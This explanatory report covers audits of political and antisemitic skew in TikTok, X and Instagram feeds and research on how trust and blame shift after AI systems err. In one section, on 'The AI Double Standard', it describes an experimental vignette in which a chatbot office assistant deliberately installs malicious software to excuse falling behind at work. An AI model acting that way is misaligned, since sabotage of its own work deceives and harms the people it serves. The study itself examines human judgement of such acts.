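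But a creator's own numbers are a poor test of the theory. Imagine a Black dancer whose last two videos, both about racism, got half her usual views. TikTok may have demoted them, viewers who came for the dancing may have scrolled past, or she may have had a bad week. She replaces "racism" with a code word in her next video, and her views recover. The drop and the recovery will both seem to confirm her theory, even though views often recover after an unusually bad week anyway and the code word may have had no effect.

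### The TikTok audit that found no large suppression

Ibrahim and Girmay tested whether TikTok suppresses one side of a political argument. Before collecting any data, they chose 67 accounts on opposite sides of three topics: US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. The accounts had between about 2,500 and 22 million followers. From April 3 to April 28, 2026, software recorded the public counts for 2,753 of their videos every hour, producing 556,946 observations. They measured reach mainly by views per 1,000 followers.

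When the researchers treated every hourly observation as separate evidence, the proof of unequal reach looked overwhelming. For Israel and Palestine, the calculated probability of such a large gap arising by chance was below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

That calculation was badly wrong, as the researchers had set out to show. It treated repeated readings of the same video as independent evidence, a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication. A video that has 5,000 views at noon will have about 5,000 at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost nothing. The researchers had chosen accounts and sorted them into sides, so the independent pieces of evidence were the accounts, and there were only a few dozen of them.

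They then reduced each account to a single figure and compared the sides using Cliff's delta, the probability that a randomly chosen account from one side has greater reach than one from the other, minus the probability that it has less. Zero means no difference, and 1 means that every account on one side has greater reach than every account on the other. Delta was 0.08 for Trump and 0.06 for Israel and Palestine, and neither differed significantly from zero.

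In a simulation, the researchers randomly assigned accounts to sides 3,000 times, so that opinion could have no real effect and any significant difference would be a false positive. The hourly method produced false positives 95% of the time. The account method produced them about 4% of the time, close to the 5% that its threshold allows.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one, and views don't rise in proportion to followers, so large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. Pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic. The software first recorded the typical pro-Israeli video 128 hours after its creation, compared with less than an hour for the typical pro-Palestinian video, so the pro-Israeli video had had much longer to collect views.

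One difference between the sides remained in the stricter analysis. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view than videos from the opposing side. This may help explain why their creators feel suppressed, since someone whose viewers respond so warmly could easily wonder why they don't have more viewers. Ibrahim and Girmay think these creators have unusually committed audiences, though they note that a high engagement rate doesn't by itself rule out suppression.

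The audit can't rule out a smaller penalty. During the test, only 31 accounts posted about Trump and 25 about Israel and Palestine. Only 11 posted about immigration enforcement, too few to support any conclusion. For the two larger topics, the audit had a 76–89% chance of detecting a delta of 0.6, but only a 63–70% chance of detecting 0.5. The uncertainty range for Trump extended to 0.49 in favour of his supporters. If a pro-Trump account beat an anti-Trump account 70% of the time, the delta would be 0.4, within that range. Most creators would probably consider losing that often a serious disadvantage.

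The researchers also selected prominent accounts through Google searches, so their results may not hold for the small creators who worry about shadow bans. View counts reflect both TikTok's decisions and viewers' choices, and researchers would need the company's own logs to separate the two.

### Audits that found a political tilt

Hazem Ibrahim also worked on an audit that did find a skew on TikTok, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). The team ran 323 experiments with sock puppets, test accounts that software operates as if they were real users. Some accounts first watched Democratic videos and others Republican ones. Over 27 weeks of the presidential campaign, the team recorded more than 280,000 recommendations to accounts in three states.

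The Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that matched their politics than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side, most of it attacking Democrats. These differences remained after the team adjusted for the videos' engagement.

This result is compatible with the later finding of no large suppression. The election audit measured what test accounts saw, while the 2026 audit measured how many views particular creators received. The tilt in 2024 was also concentrated among Republican channels with very large audiences. Cliff's delta ranks accounts and gives each equal weight, so a boost to a few very large channels would hardly change it. The feed could therefore favour Republican content overall without boosting the typical Republican creator more than the typical Democratic one.

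An earlier study of Twitter by Huszár and colleagues, described by Ibrahim and Girmay, suggests the same distinction. The researchers used a group of users that Twitter had randomly kept off its algorithmic feed. They estimated that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries, but found no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much the algorithm amplified that politician.

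The direction of a feed's skew can change. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 test accounts through servers in the United States in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model read each video's description and transcript and decided whether the simulated user would be interested. If so, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. On US politics, the feed gradually moved towards left-leaning videos, the opposite of what the 2024 audit had found. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the country may have caused this. Only 20 of their accounts followed US politics, and their method differed from the 2024 audit's, so some of the difference in results may come from the tests themselves.

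The direction of the skew also differs between platforms. Before the TikTok study, Zaki and his colleagues audited YouTube's recommendations in the United States and found a left-leaning bias, as he explained in PsyPost's *TikTok's algorithm exhibited pro-Republican bias during 2024 presidential race, study finds*.

Researchers assigned real X users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia's summary of *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a 2026 paper by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues. People who got the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Moving users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views or whom they followed.

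That last result suggests that users' decisions about whom to follow are part of the feedback loop. Once the algorithm has led someone to follow an activist, the activist's posts will keep appearing even in a chronological feed with no recommendations. An auditor of that feed would then attribute those posts to the user's free choice.

A feed can tilt this way without a political rule. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reports evidence that X favours posts designed to provoke anger. A ranker that only predicts which posts people will react to could favour them too, and this would disadvantage whichever side more of the angry posts targeted.

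### What a few accounts can show about Instagram and X

Two advocacy groups published more alarming results in November 2026. The Nexus Project, which researches antisemitism, created a new Instagram account that followed only Instagram's official account, searched for "synagogue" and watched some suggested videos. The first video was an AI-generated scene of Jews appearing to worship the Antichrist. In less than an hour, antisemitic content filled nearly the whole feed, according to the Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026). The group blames Meta, Instagram's owner, for loosening its moderation in January 2025. It says Meta stopped demoting posts that its systems flag as possibly breaking the rules.

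Meta replied that the report contained "factual inaccuracies and misrepresentations". The company said it had not removed any of its protections against antisemitism and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had remained consistent since 2025. Harrison Dupré (2026) printed Meta's statement in *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* and checked some of the claims for Futurism, a technology news site. She searched for "synagogue" on a decoy account and found a similar AI-generated video among the first results.

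Dupré then repeated the test with a new account. She searched for terms such as "rabbi" and "Judaism", and at first got a mixture of Jewish culture and hateful memes. She tapped on some of the hateful posts and scrolled through accounts that shared them, but she didn't like or follow anything. Antisemitic conspiracy theories reached her home feed within 20 minutes and had filled it within an hour, as she describes in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*. Meta responded that creating an account to engage with such content was "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case".

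Meta has a point about the home feed. Dupré had opened antisemitic posts, and the Nexus Project's account had watched a series of antisemitic videos, so both tests mostly show how quickly Instagram responds to apparent interest. The search results are harder for Meta to dismiss, because searches for ordinary Jewish terms on three accounts returned hateful material near the top, before the Nexus Project's and Dupré's new accounts had watched any. A Jewish teenager looking for a local synagogue could see the same results.

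Meta's prevalence figure doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose one Instagram user in a thousand has a feed in which half the posts are hateful, and nobody else sees any. If everyone views the same number of posts, hateful posts make up only 0.05% of all views. Meta could accurately report a low and stable average while those users had the experience Dupré described.

An earlier test is less open to the complaint about artificial behaviour. The Combat Antisemitism Movement set up two Instagram accounts that followed mainstream fitness and wellness creators, and its researchers watched the feeds without liking, sharing or commenting. The group concluded that Instagram can easily lead such users to antisemitic material and Nazi propaganda, according to The Times of Israel's *Instagram pushes mainstream wellness users toward antisemitic content, watchdog says*. The researchers may still have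 influenced the feeds by watching some videos longer than others.

The same group's study of X used a single real feed, that of Sacha Roytman of the Combat Antisemitism Movement. His team captured it six times over two days and, after removing advertisements, classified 2,810 posts. Of the 2,101 posts from accounts he didn't follow, 756 (36%) were antisemitic, compared with 2.8% of the 709 posts from accounts he followed.

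Roytman concluded that X's recommendations had filled his feed with hatred he never chose to see. The recommended posts were clearly much worse than those from accounts he followed. But someone who works against antisemitism probably opens, reads and replies to more antisemitic posts than most people do, and X may have treated that attention as interest. His feed is therefore very weak evidence of how often other users, including other Jewish users, see such posts.

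The number of posts in a study can make it look stronger than it is, as the hourly data from TikTok did. For a claim about users in general, the number of separate accounts or test runs matters more:

| Source | Feed or content tested | Amount recorded | Accounts or test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and Girmay | Political videos on TikTok, 2026 | 556,946 hourly observations | 67 creators |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | TikTok's For You feed, 2024 | More than 280,000 recommendations | 323 test runs |
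| Pecher and colleagues | TikTok's For You feed, 2025–26 | More than 80,000 videos | 68 test accounts |
| The Times of Israel | Instagram, wellness accounts | Three daily sessions of 45 minutes | 2 test accounts |
| Harrison Dupré | Instagram, new account | About a day of use | 1 test account |
| Roytman | X, his own feed | 2,810 posts | 1 real account |

Like a single screenshot, one account's feed can prove that a failure happened but not how common it is. A company that says hateful material has no place on its service should have to explain even one hateful feed. But one feed can't show that the platform treats antisemitic posts differently from other posts that hold people's attention.

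### When users are right about the skew but wrong about the cause

A platform can have a hidden rule that doesn't affect most of the users who blame it. Ibrahim and Girmay describe a study by Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes that repeatedly tested about 25,000 US Twitter accounts for shadow bans. The bans existed but were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots, so an ordinary user whose views suddenly fell would usually have been wrong to blame one.

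People also apply theories about one platform to another, or keep them after the platform has changed. A Democrat who heard about the 2024 audit might have expected TikTok to push Republican videos in late 2025, when the feed that Pecher and colleagues tested was shifting in the opposite direction. A theory based on TikTok would also have been a poor guide to YouTube, even in the same country.

Even good data can seem to support opposite complaints. In one analysis of TikTok videos about Israel and Gaza, which Ibrahim and Girmay cite, the average pro-Palestinian video had nearly five times as many views as the average pro-Israeli video. But the median pro-Palestinian video, the one in the middle when ranked by views, had fewer views than the median pro-Israeli video. A few very popular videos had raised the pro-Palestinian average. A pro-Israeli campaigner could cite the averages as evidence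 of bias, and a pro-Palestinian creator with an ordinary audience could cite the medians.

Creators can also be right that they are losing viewers but wrong about why. Someone who posts pro-Palestinian videos in Arabic might believe that TikTok is burying her opinions. To isolate the effect of opinion, Ibrahim and Girmay treated language as a possible source of error, and they found no significant gap in reach among English-language videos either. But if a recommender had less data about who enjoys Arabic videos and therefore showed them to fewer people, she would lose viewers through the same process that disadvantages obscure films, without any rule against her opinions or her language. An audit of only English videos would miss that loss.

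## How does trust change after people see an AI system make a mistake?

People usually trust an AI system less after they see it make a mistake. In some experiments, they switch to a human who makes bigger mistakes, a pattern psychologists call algorithm aversion. The effect is less general than the name suggests and depends on what the system is for. One system's failure can also make people doubt other, uninvolved AI systems.

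Most of the evidence comes from forecasting tasks and written scenarios, although one experiment simulated a music recommender. None of the experiments described here tested the effect of an insult.

### Betting against the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play the part of business-school admissions officers. Participants read eight facts about each of a series of real past students, such as test scores and work experience. They then predicted how successful the student had been compared with classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model made its own predictions from the same facts. The experiment had two stages:

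1. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 predictions and learned how far off each one was, another watched the model make 15, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.
2. Everyone then chose whether their own next ten predictions or the model's would determine their bonus. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

The model was clearly better. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' predictions. Betting on the model would have earned an average of $1.78, against $1.38 for betting on oneself. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat them. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, showed a similar pattern:

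| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of predictions | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Only their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Only the model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People who had seen the model's errors were about half a point less confident in it. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, had no statistically significant effect on participants' confidence in themselves.

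The team found the same aversion in four more experiments. In two of them, people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but watching it make predictions still made them less likely to bet on it.

Participants were partly right to lose confidence in the model. Those who had seen no predictions guessed that it would come within five percentiles of the correct answer 47% of the time, while those who had seen only the model's predictions guessed 28%. The true figure was about 18%, so seeing the model perform had made their expectations more realistic. Their mistake was to bet on their own predictions instead, which came that close only about 14% of the time.

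In most of these experiments the human forecaster was also the participant, and people may forgive themselves more easily than they forgive others. One experiment replaced the participant's own predictions with a stranger's. Seeing the stranger's errors lowered confidence in the stranger from 3.11 to 2.79, while seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model from 3.30 to 2.86. The difference between the two drops is small, but watching the model perform still reduced the number of people who bet on it. People were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. This could matter for recommenders, which replace a user's own judgement about what she will enjoy.

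Some people still relied on the model after seeing it make errors. The largest experiment had 1,036 participants. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to get an answer exactly right, 55% of people who had watched the model bet on it, compared with 63% of people who had not.

Later studies found conditions that weaken the aversion. In their 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report that people use an imperfect algorithm more if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. According to *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), a 2021 study by Berger and colleagues found that errors reduced reliance on an algorithm no more than reliance on a human if the algorithm could learn. Many recommenders meet both conditions, because users can hide items and the software learns from what they hide. But users may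 not notice the learning, and participants in the 2015 experiments thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes.

### Which tasks people will leave to an algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people preferred algorithms for numerical estimates. But it also cites earlier studies in which people relied on friends more than recommender systems for books, films and jokes.

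In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues tried to explain the conflicting results with a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants in total, that compared people's preferences for AI and for humans. Coders rated whether AI seemed more capable than a human at each task and whether the task seemed to need personal treatment. People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable and the task did not seem to need personal treatment.

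Meta-analyses put different studies on a common scale, here Cohen's d:

d = (average response to AI − average response to a human) ÷ standard deviation of the responses.

A negative d means that people prefer the human. The average d was −0.50 when AI failed either condition. If responses follow a bell curve, this means that a randomly chosen response to the human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the AI about 64% of the time.

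People are reluctant to rely on AI for some tasks, such as recommending films, because they think the task calls for someone who knows them, even though AI may be at least as good as people at it, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Across all tasks where AI seemed capable but personal treatment seemed necessary, Qin and colleagues found an effect size (d) of −0.36 in one supplementary analysis and −0.43 in another that excluded outliers.

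Most recommendations are personal by design, so this result suggests that recommender systems are at a disadvantage even before they make an error. But the studies asked people to compare AI with a human, and users of a news app rarely have that choice, because no friend can sort through 100,000 stories for them each morning. Someone who would rather get film suggestions from her sister may still use a streaming service's suggestions every night, because her sister is not always available. Her preference might matter only after the service makes a mistake, if it makes her quicker to turn the suggestions off.

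Recommendations also differ in how personal they seem. An earthquake alert can be the same for everyone in a city, while Fable's reader summaries joked about individual users' reading. The meta-analysis would predict more resistance to the summaries than to the alert, but it did not test whether people also react more strongly to errors in personal tasks.

The average aversion to AI may be shrinking. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades and found an average d of −0.21. On the same bell-curve assumption, people would favour the human in about 56% of random comparisons. The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. People responded most negatively to robots and other AI with a body.

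This trend is a reason to be cautious about the larger figure of −0.50. The articles that Qin and colleagues list as included in their meta-analysis were all published by 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot. Today's users have seen far more of AI's abilities and mistakes.

Another meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference between people's trust in human partners and their trust in software or robots that performed equally well. The evidence for equal trust was strong when researchers measured behaviour, such as relying on a partner in a risky task, but ambiguous when they asked people how much they trusted the partner.

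These results are compatible with the 2015 experiments, because people can trust a machine as much as an equally good human on average and still lose confidence in the machine faster when they see it fail.

### A music recommender that is often wrong

Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, directly tested trust in recommendations. They recruited 30 people and analysed data from 28. The participants had rated 64 songs about three months earlier, so the researchers knew each person's 15 favourite and 15 least favourite songs.

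Before each ten-second song excerpt, participants saw a prediction that they would like or dislike the song. They rated each song after hearing the excerpt, and rated their trust in the system after every tenth excerpt, both on a scale from 1 to 9. Each participant used three systems for 60 excerpts each, and the predictions were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, depending on the system. The researchers set these accuracy levels in advance and did not tell participants what they were. No real algorithm chose the songs or wrote the predictions.

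Participants trusted the 80%-accurate system most and the 20%-accurate system least. These differences appeared by the first trust rating, when the best system had made two errors and the worst had made eight. Trust did not change significantly over the remaining 50 excerpts. The most trusted system made 12 errors in all, so people evidently do not need a recommender to be perfect to trust it.

However, each system's accuracy stayed the same across the sets of ten excerpts, so participants had no new reason to change their minds. The lasting differences in trust therefore do not show that first impressions are hard to change. The study did not improve the bad system halfway through, so it could not test whether trust recovers. It also did not include a reliable system that made one glaring mistake.

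Participants' trust also didn't match how informative the messages were. A system that is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, if the user does the opposite of what it suggests. Judging by a learning model the researchers fitted to participants' ratings, people partly worked this out. With the 20%-accurate system, they came to expect more from a song after a "dislike" message than after a "like" message. Yet they trusted this system less than the 50%-accurate one, whose messages were no better than chance. When deciding whether to trust a recommender, people may care about being misled as well as about how much they can learn from it.

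The messages changed how much people enjoyed the music. A "dislike" message lowered ratings of songs they had liked by 0.78 points on average, and a "like" message raised ratings of songs they had disliked by 0.55. "Dislike" messages also lowered ratings about a quarter of a point more when they came from the 80%-accurate system than from the 20%-accurate one. This suggests another danger of trusting a skewed recommender. If a film app gave foreign films unfairly low match scores, viewers who trusted the scores might enjoy those films less even when they watched them, though the experiment did not test this.

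### Does one failure lower trust in other AI systems?

A recommender's mistake could also damage trust in products from other companies. Longoni and colleagues studied this kind of spillover in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, mostly using written scenarios about government services.

In one experiment, 205 people read about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state had cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make errors. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (d = 0.36). Two similar experiments, one with a nationally representative US sample and the other with people who had a technology background, found almost the same difference.

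The researchers call this algorithmic transference and explain it by people's belief that algorithms are alike. Someone who hears about a careless clerk in Arkansas knows that Kentucky's clerk is a different person, but may assume that the two states' benefits algorithms are similar. In another experiment, some participants read that a different contractor had trained each state's algorithm and that the algorithms had little in common. The difference between algorithms and people then nearly disappeared, with averages of 4.64 and 4.45.

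Distrust can spill over from one algorithm to another and affect what people say they will do. Parents read the same story of failure about either an algorithm or a person, then said how willing they would be to apply for family benefits if their own state used the same kind of decision-maker. Those who read about an algorithm were less willing (d = 0.55). The largest gap concerned child abuse prevention. Participants who read that one police department's algorithm had failed rated their trust in another department that used an algorithm at 2.52 out of 7, compared with 4.02 among those who read about people in both departments (d = 1.13).

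That last figure probably overstates the spillover. Nobody in the experiment rated the second department without first reading about a failure, and many people might not trust an algorithm with child abuse cases anyway. The benefits experiments had the same weakness. Still, a general dislike of algorithms can't easily explain why information about different contractors almost eliminated the difference.

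Spillover also depends on whether people blame the technology or the company. In another experiment, participants thought a second algorithm was more likely to fail after the first algorithm failed (5.14) than a second brand was after the first brand failed (4.21). If the same is true of recommenders, the early reports that AI wrote Google's slur alert could have made readers warier of other companies' alerts too.

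### Judging all AIs by one

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied deliberate wrongdoing. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind at work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely such assistants in general were to behave immorally. Reading about the sabotage raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. People therefore generalised from one assistant to others in both cases, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

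In a second experiment, with 684 people, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. People rated AIs in general at 3.61 after reading about an AI's sabotage and 2.51 after the neutral story, a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Reading about a human's sabotage hardly affected ratings of humans in general, which were 4.15, compared with 4.05 after the neutral story.

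The "double standard" in the title refers to how much opinions changed. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally. The experiments also measured moral judgement, and someone can think a system behaves well without trusting its film suggestions.

A recommender that sends an insulting alert is also very different from a chatbot that sabotages its colleagues. If people consider the insult an accident, they may generalise less from it than from deliberate sabotage. Or they may generalise more, since a flaw in widely used software seems more likely to exist elsewhere than one assistant's bad intentions. Neither experiment can show which of these happens.

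### Why an insult may not work like a wrong prediction

The music experiment suggests that trust depends on how often a system is right. Suppose a reading app makes 60 recommendations, 59 excellent and one a racist joke. The app is right 98% of the time, so if only accuracy mattered, its user should trust it more than any system in the music experiment. But accuracy does not easily explain why Tiana Trammell, who had usually enjoyed Fable's summaries, deleted the app after an offensive one and the company's response.

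Cheung and colleagues say that trust in a machine can depend on how it works and what its makers intended it to do, as well as how well it performs, but their experiment varied only performance. An insulting recommendation could make a user question the company's intentions or its respect for people like her, and a long run of good recommendations might not reassure her.

Users may also see an insult as an especially stupid mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people expected the statistical model to be better than humans at avoiding obvious mistakes. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reports lab experiments in which people drew overly broad conclusions when AI failed at tasks that humans find easy. Feiya's accounting app compared a father's new clothes to burial clothes, which most people would know not to do. A user who saw that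 remark might reasonably conclude that the app lacks tact, but she might also start to doubt its arithmetic, which could be sound.

Research on consumers has not established whether ethical failures damage trust more than ordinary errors. *Dark Side of Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analytic review, lists unreliable service and ethically questionable service among the risks that can make people distrust AI. It describes earlier findings on AI risks and consumer resistance as inconsistent.

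The experiments also used errors that nobody could dispute. A student's rank was a matter of record, and Longoni and colleagues deliberately chose decisions that were plainly wrong. But people often disagree about whether a message is offensive. A Muslim might welcome a Ramadan greeting that insults an Arab Christian. A study that scored the greeting the same way for both would either misclassify the Muslim's reaction or miss the Christian's reason for losing trust.

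## Do people blame a company less when an algorithm caused the offence?

People sometimes blame a company less when an algorithm caused the offence, but a company that runs a modern recommender probably can't count on this. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that people usually judged a company less harshly if they read that an algorithm rather than an employee had made a harmful mistake. This advantage disappeared when the algorithm learned from data, worked interactively with customers or had a human name, and it reversed when the algorithm had to judge people's personalities.

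Two of these experiments described recommenders, one on Twitter's home timeline and one at a fashion retailer. Most of the other evidence comes from written scenarios about advertisements, hiring or university admissions, and from research on customer-service chatbots.

### Why an algorithm might attract less blame

The explanation comes from a 2007 theory by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, which holds that people judge the mind of any entity, such as a person, a dog or a robot, on two capacities. Agency is the capacity to intend and act, which includes planning, self-control and telling right from wrong. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger and pain. The more agency people see in an entity, the more responsible they hold it for harm, so they blame a toddler less than an adult for breaking the same vase.

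Srinivasan and Abi apply this to companies in three steps:

1. People see less agency in an algorithm than in an employee.
2. They therefore hold the algorithm less responsible for the harm.
3. They therefore think less badly of the company.

The third step is the least obvious, because the company chose the algorithm just as it chose its employees. Perhaps people see an employee's bad behaviour as a sign of what the whole company is like, but see an algorithm's offensive output as an accident.

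To test the theory, the researchers showed 251 people a tweet about Fiat Chrysler's recall of 4.8 million vehicles with a cruise control problem. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and the rest read that employees had. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm 3.65 for agency and the employees 4.87. For responsibility, the scores were 4.53 and 5.11. Brand attitude, the average of five ratings, such as bad to good and low to high quality, was 4.59 after the algorithm's mistake and 4.17 after the employees'.

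The three steps explain only part of that 0.42-point difference. The algorithm scored 1.22 points lower for agency. Each point of agency went with 0.39 points more responsibility, and each point of responsibility with a brand attitude 0.28 points lower. Multiplying these gives the contribution of the whole chain:

1.22 × 0.39 × 0.28 ≈ 0.13.

Another result worked against the theory. Among people who assigned equal responsibility, those who saw more agency in whoever or whatever made the mistake liked the brand more, by 0.31 points for each point of agency. This alone would have made the brand's rating about 0.38 points lower when an algorithm was at fault. Most of the leniency must therefore have come from something the researchers didn't measure, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms may be at work. Participants rated the brand before answering the questions about agency and responsibility,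 so their opinion of Fiat Chrysler may have influenced their answers.

### A smaller loss is still a loss

Leniency doesn't mean that the company escapes unharmed. In a preliminary experiment, 403 people read about HMS Investments, an invented financial company that used either algorithms or human managers. Some read that an error had lost customers' money, while others read only that the company reduced its clients' risks. Brand attitudes were as follows:

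| Who did the work | No error | Error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.55 | 4.55 | 1.00 |
| Human | 5.31 | 3.63 | 1.68 |

The company lost about 40% less goodwill when an algorithm caused the error. Without an error, the two versions of the company did not differ significantly, so participants didn't simply prefer companies that use algorithms. But this error cost people money and did not insult anyone, so the 40% is not an estimate of how lenient people would be about an insulting alert.

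In most of the experiments, participants read about harm to someone else. The exception was a laboratory study in which 177 students typed out a newspaper article and then heard that a glitch in Qualtrics, the survey software, had lost their work. When the person running the session blamed an algorithm error, 64.3% agreed to type the article again, compared with 42.1% when the explanation was a human error. People can therefore be more lenient about an algorithm's error than a human's even when they suffer the harm themselves, at least when that harm is wasted time.

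### A racist advertisement and offensive tweets

In one experiment, 157 participants read that Qualtronics, an invented electronics retailer, had advertised a fundraising campaign for the World Health Organization with a headline urging people to "Destroy the Chinese Virus". Some read that algorithms had designed the advertisement, and others that managers had. Both groups read that the company apologised and changed the headline after offended customers complained. Participants could then donate any part of their 150-cent payment through Qualtronics. They gave an average of 20.7 cents when algorithms had made the error and 7.8 cents when managers had.

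The ratio is striking, but the measure is indirect, because withholding a donation hurts the World Health Organization more than Qualtronics. The study also had no version with an inoffensive headline, so nobody knows how much people would have given without the offence.

Participants still held people responsible when they read that an algorithm had made the error. They rated how far a human at Qualtronics had caused it on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.81 among those who had read about algorithms and 6.29 among those who had read about managers. Participants apparently assumed that somebody had chosen, instructed or approved the algorithm, but those who had read about algorithms still gave more than those who had read about managers.

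In the experiment closest to an ordinary recommender, Srinivasan and Abi told 310 people that errors had caused Twitter's timelines to display inappropriate tweets, which offended some users. One group read that employees decided which tweets to display, another that algorithms did, and a third that machine learning algorithms did, with an explanation that these learn from past data. Attitude towards Twitter was 4.20 in the employee group, 4.76 in the algorithm group and 4.21 in the machine learning group.

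The plain algorithm's 0.56-point advantage is modest. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the algorithm group would rate Twitter higher than one from the employee group about 60% of the time. A short mention of learning removed the advantage.

This works against actual platforms. Srinivasan and Abi list Amazon, Netflix and Spotify recommendations, and much of the content on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, as products of machine learning. The version of Twitter that received leniency was therefore the less realistic one. The journal's press release, Weingarden's *When Algorithms Go Bad*, introduces the research with Facebook's News Feed and Amazon's recommendations. Both systems would lose the leniency if people knew how they worked.

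### Algorithms that seem more human

Learning was one of four features that Srinivasan and Abi expected to make an algorithm seem more human and therefore more blameworthy. They tested each feature in a separate experiment:

| Feature | Algorithm without it | Algorithm with it | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Charles" | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Learning from past data | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
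| Judging personality, not test scores | 4.46 | 3.76 | 4.28 for personality, 3.99 for test scores |
| Choosing clothes together with the customer | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.48 with the customer, 3.37 without |

Naming a financial program "Charles" also reduced how much people offered to donate through the company after the program had lost customers' money. The 372 participants could promise up to $5 of a possible bonus to a hunger charity. They offered an average of $2.05 after the unnamed algorithm's error, $1.60 after Charles's and $1.57 after a human manager's.

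The experiment on personality tested bias directly. Four hundred people read that a leading US university had wrongly rejected hundreds of qualified Asian-American applicants. In one version, the university had used incorrect test scores that were too low. In the other, it had rated the applicants lower on traits such as likability, courage and kindness. People judged the university less harshly when an algorithm rather than a person had made the mistake with test scores, but more harshly when an algorithm had made the mistake about personality.

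People seem to have objected specifically to an algorithm rating personality, which fits the earlier finding that people resist AI in tasks that seem to need personal treatment. Low kindness ratings for a whole ethnic group also look like a stereotype, whereas a wrong test score looks like a clerical error. But the stereotype alone probably didn't cause the anger, because when employees did the rating, people judged the university no more harshly for mistakes about personality than for mistakes about test scores.

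Offensive recommendations can resemble either mistake. Google's news alert apparently replaced a euphemism with the slur it stood for, which is a bit like entering the wrong test score. Fable's summary included a joke about what a Black woman's reading implied about her, which is closer to rating her personality. If the admissions result applies here, people would have been less lenient toward Fable than toward Google, but no experiment has compared the two.

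The clothing experiment tested another kind of recommender. Its 328 student participants read that a retailer's stylists had misled customers into buying expensive clothes that didn't suit them. Participants were somewhat lenient towards the retailer when an algorithm just picked the clothes. This leniency disappeared when the algorithm was interactive, letting customers see how the clothes would look on them and help choose. A shopping assistant that discusses a customer's taste with her would presumably count as interactive too.

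Srinivasan and Abi did not report measuring perceived agency in any of these four experiments. The results fit their theory, but also fit the simpler idea that people expect more from a system that learns, talks or has a name, and feel more let down when it fails.

### Less outrage at discrimination, but not always at the company

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, studied reactions to bias in hiring. In their main scenario, an algorithm or a human resources specialist gave each job applicant between one and five stars and passed the highest-rated ones to a committee. The algorithm or specialist had systematically given women fewer stars. A recommender similarly scores items and shows users the highest-scoring ones.

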